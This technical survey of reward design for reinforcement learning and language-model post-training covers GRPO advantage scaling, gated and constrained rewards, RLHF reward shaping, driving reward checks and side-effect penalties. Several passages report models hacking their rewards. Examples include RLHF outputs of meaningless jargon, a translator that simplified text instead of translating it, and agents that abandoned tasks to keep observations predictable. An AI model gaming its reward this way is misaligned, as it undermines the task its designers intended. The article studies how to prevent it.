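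The second condition may also be stricter than a designer wants. Han and colleagues point out that a longer correct beginning is sometimes real progress on a hard problem, and Cliff is meant to reward such progress. Progress and padding receive the same advantages, so only the teacher can separate them. On wrong answers that people had also marked, the best teacher placed the first mistake an average of about 1.2 sentences from the human mark, and the weakest about 4.5.

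## Does a bound on rewards still hold during training?

The bounds so far compare rewards or returns, but GRPO trains a language model on advantages. It computes them by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and this division can undo a bound. In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one group of three answers has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get advantages of −1, 0 and 1, even though the answers in the second group are almost equally good. Capping a side reward at 0.05 therefore limits how much it adds to the reward, but not how strongly it affects training.

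### Why a small weight cancels out

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on 30 competition problems without giving it the solutions. The model answered each problem eight times. An answer earned 1 if it agreed with the most common result and −1 if it didn't. Agreeing answers also received an auxiliary reward λb, where b depended on how the model's uncertainty rose and fell during the answer. With λ = 0.1 and b between −0.5 and 0.5, the auxiliary reward could add or subtract at most 0.05. An agreeing answer therefore earned at least 0.95, which was always more than the −1 for a disagreeing answer.

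When all eight answers agree, however, the main reward is the same for all of them and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The advantage is then

λ(b − b̄) / (λs + ε) = (b − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

where b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of b in the group, and ε is a constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. At λ = 0.1, ε/λ is 0.00001, so λ has almost no effect on the result. Lowering λ to 0.001 would still leave ε/λ at only 0.001.

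Suppose the auxiliary reward adds 0.05 to half of the agreeing answers and subtracts 0.05 from the rest. If four of the eight answers agree, the favoured ones have an advantage only 0.09 higher than the other agreeing answers. If all eight agree, the difference is 1.87, which is as large as the gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers in the mixed group. Without the auxiliary reward, the unanimous group would have had no effect on training at all. (The eight answers may also all be wrong.)

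Gwak and Ritter don't consider this a fault because they wanted the model to learn from differences between equally correct answers. But it makes their results harder to interpret. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5 percent after training without the auxiliary reward and 27.6 percent with it. On the three benchmarks that the model had not trained on, the gain was 1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.9.

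They also trained a model with random numbers in place of b. On CriticBench, where a model judges whether a given answer is correct, the random rewards raised accuracy from 66.8 to 68.0 percent, as much as the real ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from letting unanimous groups contribute to training, whatever the auxiliary reward measures. Gwak and Ritter suggest a stricter control that shuffles the real values of b among the agreeing answers.

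### When every attempt fails

The same cancellation happens when every attempt in a group fails, which is common early in training on hard tasks. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied agents that earned a reward of 10 for completing a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Before each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next and earned λ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step.

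These changes telescope, so at λ = 0.1 they alter the total reward of an episode by at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success. (The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.)

The bound applies to the sum of rewards over an episode, which the training method never used. The method pooled the rewards from every step of every attempt, up to 200 values, and scaled each one by the pool's standard deviation. In a pool of 200, a single value can lie up to 14 standard deviations from the mean. Wang measured advantages of about ±7 to ±9 for λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with no trend across the values of λ.

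All three agents' success rates fell to 0 or 1 percent by the end, while their predictions became almost perfectly accurate. They had learned to keep their surroundings predictable instead of doing the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents without the prediction reward. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed helped less, and success stayed about 10 points lower.

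Scaling up a small reward isn't always harmful. Wang's baseline agents had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. The same division enlarged this penalty in the same groups, but none of the agents collapsed. An agent can reduce that penalty only by choosing valid actions. The prediction reward did damage because it kept varying between steps and the agent could raise it without making progress on the task.

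### The reward that varies most

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each reward influences the advantage when several are summed. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. The maximum size of a reward doesn't appear in this formula.

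Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an unrelated style reward is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. When half of the answers are correct, the correlation with total reward is 0.96 for correctness and 0.28 for style. When 99 percent are correct, the correlations are 0.57 and 0.82. Style becomes more strongly correlated with total reward than correctness because the model has become good at the task, although neither reward has changed.

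Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's only 36 percent of the time.

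To fix this, they standardise each reward separately before adding them. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model 69 percent of the time. But separate standardisation also gives full weight to a reward that barely varies within a group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a bonus that the designer wants to count. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct answer in a group by 1 + C. The standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the advantages stay almost the same whatever C is.

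### Paying only for correct answers

A designer can also withhold an auxiliary reward until the model succeeds at the task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that showed why this might be needed. The agent answered questions by looking things up. Its main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match the correct answer. Verma added a reward for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

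When the rewards were simply added together, the agent could collect the reward for good habits whether or not its answer was right. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the maximum length was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

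Verma then multiplied the auxiliary total by a gate that opens as F1 rises:

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1) × auxiliary total

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at F1 = 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being well sourced. Verma reports that the agent stopped raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. In a later comparison, a run without the gate survived but did worse. A run with F1 as the only reward collapsed by about step 600 after making more and more searches, so the auxiliary rewards were useful too.

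The gate removes penalties as well as rewards from wrong answers, so when the agent can't answer a question, it is penalized no more for a hundred searches than for one. Penalties on correct answers also still need a bound. A fully correct answer earns 1 + 0.73 times the auxiliary total, so it earns less than a wrong answer if its penalties exceed its auxiliary rewards by more than 1.37.

A partly correct answer can also outscore a fully correct one. An answer with F1 = 0.7 and an auxiliary total of 0.65 earns slightly more than 1, the reward for a fully correct answer with an auxiliary total of zero. Under GRPO, the scale of the gate can cancel, as λ did. If all answers in a group have F1 = 0.1, the auxiliary rewards alone determine the advantages, even though the gate has shrunk them to a twentieth of their original size.

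The gate also can't help a model that almost never succeeds at its task, because it blocks nearly all of the auxiliary reward. In that case, Verma recommends giving partial credit, starting with easier problems, or first training the model on worked examples.

### Where a gated reward still takes over

In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) measured what a gate misses and developed a way to correct it. They trained each model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task has a primary reward p between 0 and 1, such as correctness in mathematics or the share of criteria met in writing. An answer passes if p is at least 0.5.

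A passing answer keeps its auxiliary score s, while a failing answer gets the smaller of s and p. Every task has an auxiliary reward for length, which is full for any answer up to a reference length and falls to zero at twice that length. Writing tasks also have an auxiliary reward from a model trained on human preferences. The training method, GDPO, standardises each reward within a group of eight answers and adds the results.

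Suppose all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the other seven. That answer is 0.00875 below the mean, and the standard deviation is 0.01/√8, or 0.00354, so its standardised score is −0.00875/0.00354 = −2.47. The primary reward doesn't affect this score because it is the same for all eight answers. A difference of 0.5 would also have given −2.47, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference.

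Suppose a second group has four correct answers with full auxiliary scores and four wrong answers. The gate sets the auxiliary scores of the wrong answers to 0, so both rewards are 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones. Each reward has a standard deviation of 0.535, so a wrong answer gets −0.5/0.535 = −0.935 from each, or −1.87 in total. A correct answer in the first group is therefore penalized more for a difference of 0.01 than a wrong answer in the second group is for being wrong.

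Part of this contrast comes from comparing one answer in eight with four in eight. A single wrong answer among seven correct ones would score −4.95. When both cases involve one answer in eight, a negligible difference in length counts half as much as a wrong answer, which is still far more than a designer would want.

The gate also fails in groups where the primary reward takes many values. An essay that meets 60 percent of the criteria and one that meets 90 percent both pass, so the weaker essay can get a higher total if its length score is much better.

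Leng and colleagues measured how often the auxiliary rewards conflicted with the primary reward while training Qwen3-4B-Base. For writing, the share of the length reward that conflicted with the primary reward's ranking, measured by squared standardised scores, grew from 29 to 60 percent. A reward unrelated to the primary would average 75 percent on this measure in groups of eight. For mathematics, all answers were correct in 16 percent of the groups used late in training, so the length reward alone determined the ranking in those groups.

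Dropping the gated rewards raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3, so it wasn't a good solution.

### Restoring the order

CONCUR changes the standardised auxiliary scores as little as possible, measured by squared differences, so that they meet two conditions. An answer with a higher primary reward can't have a lower auxiliary score, and all answers with the maximum primary reward must have equal auxiliary scores.

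To do this, CONCUR first averages the auxiliary scores of the answers at the maximum primary reward. It then sorts all the answers by primary reward and, wherever neighbouring auxiliary scores are out of order, replaces them with their average. Suppose three essays meet 50, 70 and 90 percent of the criteria and have standardised length scores of −1, 1 and 0. The last two scores are out of order, so both become 0.5. The second and third essays still score higher on length than the first, but the second no longer scores higher than the third. In the group of eight correct answers, all the auxiliary scores become 0, including the one that was −2.47.

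Leng and colleagues proved that these steps always find the unique closest scores that meet the conditions. If the primary reward gates all the others and every weight is positive, the total can never reverse the primary reward's order within a group. The answer with the higher primary score also scores at least as high on every auxiliary reward, so its total must be higher. This guarantee holds however large the rewards are, unlike one that relies on the weight gaps in a lexicographic ranking.

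The proof concerns the scores of the answers in a group, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will do better on the primary reward after an update. The method also gives priority to any difference in the primary reward, however small, so it doesn't suit a designer who would accept a slightly worse essay if it were much shorter.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. CONCUR-T applies both conditions throughout. CONCUR-A lifts the second condition for an auxiliary reward that, among passing answers, has agreed with the primary reward more often than contradicted it.

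| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Writing | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO with all rewards | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| Gated rewards at half weight | 43.3 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 54.6 |
| Gated rewards dropped | 49.2 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| First condition only | 42.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 55.5 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
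| CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 58.8 |

Halving the weights recovered only 2 of the 7.9 points lost in mathematics. GDPO applies the weights after standardising, so halving them changes the −2.47 to −1.24, which is still large for a difference of 0.01.

The first condition accounts for most of the gain in writing, where the auxiliary reward often contradicted the primary reward. It can't affect mathematics, because the gate already puts every wrong answer at the bottom. The gain in mathematics comes from giving all correct answers the same auxiliary score. An earlier method that instead ranks only the correct answers by the auxiliary reward had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on all three models tested.

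Leng and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, but the resulting model scored only 40.9 in mathematics. The same change had helped Wang's agents because their prediction reward was tiny until the division enlarged it. Removing the division doesn't limit rewards that are already large, and this length reward can be as large as the reward for a correct answer.

On all three models, both versions of CONCUR scored more than 4 points above GDPO on average. But on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, dropping the gated rewards gave better results in mathematics and code than either version. CONCUR-A also did worse than CONCUR-T in code on Qwen3-8B-Base, after it lifted the second condition because agreement was barely positive. Leng and colleagues therefore recommend CONCUR-T by default.

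CONCUR also loses some of the benefit the auxiliary rewards were meant to provide. In mathematics, the length scores of correct answers fell during training because a short correct answer no longer earned more reward than a long one.

The writing results are less certain than the rest because the model that judged the essays in training also scored the writing tests. With a different judge, the gains over GDPO were smaller. All the evidence comes from one mixture of tasks, in which four of the five gated rewards concern length.

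### Ceilings and saturating rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Its scores have no fixed maximum, and the highest ones are often unreliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether limiting the scores helps.

In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured its win rate, the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those from before reinforcement learning. When the reward had no upper limit, it kept rising while the win rate fell. Some answers strung technical terms together without meaning, and others were long but never addressed the question. Capping the reward reduced the problem, and lower caps worked better. A larger penalty for departing from the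 original model had a similar effect.

A hard ceiling treats all scores above it as equal. Fu and colleagues preferred a reward that levels off gradually:

reward = σ(score − reference score)

The reference score is the score of an answer from the original model, and the resulting reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. Improving an answer from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while improving it from 4 to 5 points above adds only 0.011, so raising an already high score brings little extra reward. Functions that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly did worse.

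The next table gives win rates after one pass through the training data, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a similar sigmoid, limited only from above | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score above the reference | 70.8% |

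Clipping limits the reward at every moment, but it failed completely, probably because the limits followed the running mean and so rose as the model learned to exploit the reward model. The rescaled reward did well at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while the win rate with the sigmoid held up.

Fu and colleagues explain the benefit mainly through PPO's critic, the second network that estimates the baseline. Very large rewards make returns vary widely, which makes the critic's estimates unstable. They proved that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². At the γ of 0.999 used in the experiments, this limit is one million, which is too high to give a useful estimate of the actual variance. A single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of an answer can't have a variance above 0.25.

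GRPO, which has no critic, also undoes much of the levelling off. Suppose three answers score 4, 4.5 and 5 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses their rewards to 0.982, 0.989 and 0.993, but GRPO then rescales them to advantages of −1.07, 0.16 and 0.91, close to the −1, 0 and 1 that the raw scores would have given. The saturating reward therefore makes almost no difference when all the answers in a group score highly, which is when exploitation is most likely.

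The experiments with GRPO fit this. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with the raw score, and to about 62 percent with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84 percent against 81. Wang likewise argues that a limit on the return no longer holds after scaling within a group.

Even with PPO, the sigmoid did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave the researchers more time to stop training before the win rate fell. The sigmoid also can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong answers higher. Once the reward model's predicted preference rose above about 0.8, it no longer tracked the actual win rate well, but the sigmoid still gives a higher reward for 0.95 than for 0.8.

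## How are rewards set and checked when no bound can be computed?

The bounds so far require estimates of what the task is worth and how much a side effect could earn. For a car on a public road, nobody has those figures. A designer can still calculate the returns of a few possible outcomes by hand and check whether better outcomes get higher returns.

### How many safe trips is a crash worth?

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a car that earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for crashing. If it makes progress for four steps and then crashes, its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0, so a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

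A reward function can also rank the outcomes correctly and still favor a policy that crashes far too often. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this comparison into a check. They look for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

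parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash at which the car breaks even. Rearranging gives

successful trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (success − parked)

One of their cases is a reward function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for cars crossing an intersection. The car receives a reward of −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

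| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | 100 | −1 |

The break-even ratio is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5.1 successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash adds half a crossing, so the car breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km. Any car that crashes less often gets a higher return by driving than by waiting.

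Knox and colleagues leave out discounting. Including it at γ = 0.99 per step would raise the ratio only to about 6.7.

The same formula gives the penalty needed for a stricter standard. Based on estimates by Knox and colleagues, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once every 2,000 km. Requiring even that level of safety on a 20-metre crossing would take a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. An untrained agent may respond to such a large penalty by standing still, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

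Software that limits rewards to a fixed range can undo the designer's choice of reward values. In another of Knox's examples, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked is worth 0, the car must complete a million successful trips per crash for driving to break even. Clipping all rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces that to one successful trip per crash.

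### How published driving rewards did

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They could not apply every check to every publication.

| Problem | How many had it |
|---|---|
| The reward includes hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane's centre | 13 of 19 |
| Crashing halfway has a higher return than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
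| The reward favours driving even for a car that crashes more often than a drunk teenager | 9 of 9 |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| The publication omits part of the problem's specification | 9 of 10 |

One of the nine reward functions in the second and third rows was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The strictest of the nine breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. (The paper's appendix gives that function's crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The correct figure is about −2,342, and it leads to the published 1.02 km.)

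Under the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a car that crashes can get a higher return than one that stays parked. The function adds 1 for each metre of progress, but subtracts only 0.00002 for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashes after 500 metres has a return of about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

In all nine cases a successful trip had the highest return, so a car that could drive safely would do so. The results therefore don't mean that the trained cars drove into things on purpose. The rewards go wrong when a car can't drive safely, because driving still has a higher return than not driving. Knox and colleagues also found no blatant loopholes in the cars' learned behaviour, and suspected that designers had already removed them by trial and error.

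*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still put too little emphasis on designing rewards, particularly on how to combine conflicting objectives.

Rewards are easier to check when the return measures a real quantity, such as time or money. For example, if an agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches the goal, its undiscounted return is minus the number of steps it took. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit for driving rewards, which would let a designer compare the cost of a collision with the cost of fuel or a passenger's time.

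### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Most designers revise a reward until the agent behaves well. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the consequences with a small task called Hungry-Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps in which it isn't hungry.

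A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, training ten agents for each reward function and setting. They ranked the functions by the agents' scores, changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They also compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. A rank correlation of 1 between two rankings means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

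| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Many of the 5,196 reward functions were probably poor, and chance differences among them could explain some of the disorder. But the best reward functions also changed from one setting to another. When Booth and colleagues compared the best reward function in one setting with the top three from another, it was significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

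In one case, the reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, agents avoided hunger for about 94,000 steps with γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. The optimal policy can't explain this gap, because at either discount factor an agent can earn more than −1 only by eating while it isn't thirsty, which is the task. The reward was sound, but the agents with γ = 0.99 learned from it badly, and a bound on optimal behaviour would not have revealed this problem.

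### What experts did

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward function and choose a learning algorithm. The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions had the right optimal policy. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 percent of the experts submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task.

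One expert set the rewards at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is only hungry, so it earns about 0.5 per step. If it goes to eat instead, it has about ten steps on average before it gets thirsty and must turn back. It earns 0.5 per step on the way to the food, 1 while eating and −0.05 on the way back.

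By a rough calculation, these trips earn an average reward of 0.67 per step when the food is 3 steps away and 0.41 when it is 9 steps away. At 9 steps, the agent does better by never leaving the water. The expert had created a repeatable side reward, and the distance to the food determined whether it outweighed the intended task, as in the loop inequality.

Eighty-three percent of the experts chose their rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all the experts rewarded intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

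Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them too closely to one learner. They counted an expert as overfitting if any reward function the expert had discarded did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because a final choice that was better on average could fail it, and each comparison used ten training runs. The 53 percent figure is firmer because it comes from computing the optimal policy for each submission.

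Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the true reward separate from any hints meant to speed up learning. The designer can then tune the hints freely and judge the agent by the true reward alone. They would change the true reward only if the agent's behaviour showed that the designer had misunderstood something about the task.

### Searching for weights or stating limits

Tuning gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a video-game character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time. It also had to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99 percent of the time. Each violation carried a penalty, and the team tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

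With the marker requirement alone, all seven penalties worked and many of the agents also did the task well. With the marker and lava requirements together, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 combinations did.

The team trained only one agent per combination, so it may have missed some good weights because of bad luck in training. A finer search might have found others. But a designer searching for weights would face the same obstacles.

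In Roy and colleagues' alternative, the designer states the limits and the algorithm learns the weights. For each requirement, an indicator is 1 on every step in which the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of steps in violation. The designer writes "at most 1 percent of steps on lava", and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for lava during training, as other constrained methods do.

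This kind of limit is easier to choose than a weight because it describes behaviour directly. The designer can also reverse it without giving the agent a reason to prolong or shorten the episode, whereas changing the sign of a per-step reward might do so.

When the team set a limit that was impossible to meet, the penalty for breaking it grew until learning collapsed. They fixed this by making all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1. With five limits at once, the agent obeyed all of them but stopped pursuing the goal. The team then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes, and used that requirement's weight to strengthen the main reward. With this change, the agent met every limit and did the task.

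These agents trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million in the weight search, so the results aren't directly comparable. The approach also worked with four limits in a larger game world, after up to 50 million steps. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO.

### Penalties for side effects nobody listed

Limits and penalties cover only the harms that the designer thought of. An impact penalty is meant to cover the rest by charging the agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

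task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, such as the state the agent started in, and β is the weight of the penalty.

They explain the choice of β with two examples. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase rather than break it to save a little time. A robot making an omelette, however, has to break eggs. The weight must therefore satisfy

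gain from the shortcut / impact of breaking the vase < β < value of the omelette / impact of breaking the eggs

Suppose the shortcut saves 2 units of reward and breaking the vase has an impact of 0.1, while the omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs has an impact of 0.2. Any β between 20 and 250 protects the vase and permits the omelette. If the shortcut saved 30 units, protecting the vase would require a β above 300, which would rule out the omelette. A suitable β exists only if every effect the designer wants brings more reward per unit of impact than every effect the designer doesn't want.

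The baseline also affects the size of the penalty. If the robot is compared with its starting state at every step, a broken vase incurs the penalty β × d repeatedly, for a total of up to 100 times the single penalty at γ = 0.99.

### Measuring impact

The simplest measure of impact is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

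Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in s, and it is multiplied by a discount factor for each step the agent needs to get there. Without discounting, it is the probability that the agent can ever reach s.

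Breaking the only vase in a room rules out every state in which it is intact, which is half of all states, so d is 0.5. In a room with ten vases, the first breakage also rules out half of the states, but the second rules out half of the remainder and adds only 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. If breaking each vase saves the robot 2 units of reward, a β above 4 protects the first vase, but protecting the last would take a β above 2,048. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose the weights.

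Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward for action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Each Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get from an auxiliary reward i, which need not be related to the task. If pushing a box into a corner lowers that return from 10 to 7, the penalty is 3λ. The penalty would also be 3λ if the push raised the return to 13. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will also preserve what people care about.

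The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. When they compared the present with the starting state using relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. When they instead compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents in another environment rescued a vase that was about to fall off a belt to get the reward, then put it back to be broken.

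Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, but it works less well when doing nothing would cause harm. For example, if an agent is driving on a winding road and would crash without steering, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight β separately for each penalty and environment. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for safe performance. A designer facing unknown side effects would have no such score, so the experiments show that a suitable weight existed but not how to find it without one.

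### Results from SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much it disturbs fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect its reward.

They first tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. A λ of 1 gave the best compromise in levels where nothing changed by itself, but the agents still caused considerable damage. At higher values, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished. In levels that generated new cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the generators.

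Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, using one auxiliary reward that a neural network produced from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% of the level without a penalty | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
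| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, random generators | 39% | 11% higher |

They tuned the settings on the first task only and then reused them, which is a fairer test than choosing a new weight for each environment. The simple cell-by-cell penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, it usually earned no reward.

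AUP reduced side effects without a list of what to protect, but it didn't eliminate them. Turner and colleagues also evaluated the agents on their training levels, where side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels.

The agent's behavior still depended on the penalty weight λ, which rose to 0.1 during training in the main experiments. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so once λ is large enough, the penalty for every useful action exceeds its reward.

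### Stating how much of the task to give up

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) replaces the weight with a limit, called the slack, on how much task performance the agent may sacrifice. The agent first works out the best it could do on the task, then causes as little harm as it can while staying within the slack of that best performance.

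In one example, a robot pushing a box can take a short route across a rug, dirtying it, or a longer route around it. Suppose the short route takes 20 steps and the longer one takes 23. The designer only has to decide whether a clean rug is worth three extra steps, without choosing a numerical reward penalty for dirt.

An algorithm can compute the smallest slack that avoids all harm once the agent knows which actions are harmful. It finds the best return for the task, first with all actions allowed and then with the harmful ones forbidden. The difference is the slack needed, which is three steps here. If the agent can't complete the task without the harmful actions, the algorithm reports that no slack is enough.

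To enforce the slack δ, the underlying method uses the same kind of tolerance as Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic agents. It lets each choice lose at most (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss to at most δ. Applied literally, this tolerance is too strict for a detour, because the agent takes the whole loss in one choice. At the experiments' γ of 0.95, the designer would need to set δ to 20 times that loss to allow the detour.

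The agent learns which actions are harmful from people's feedback or from trial and error in a simulator. In tests on 15 × 15 grids, 500 questions about randomly chosen actions were enough to reduce harm substantially. The agent needed fewer examples when a person watched and corrected it. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never visited. When harm was avoidable, the required slack was typically within 15 percent of the task's cost.

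A weighted penalty based on the same learned model of harm did poorly. It did much better with a perfect model, and sometimes about as well as an agent with advance knowledge of every side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested only weights from 0.1 to 0.9, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

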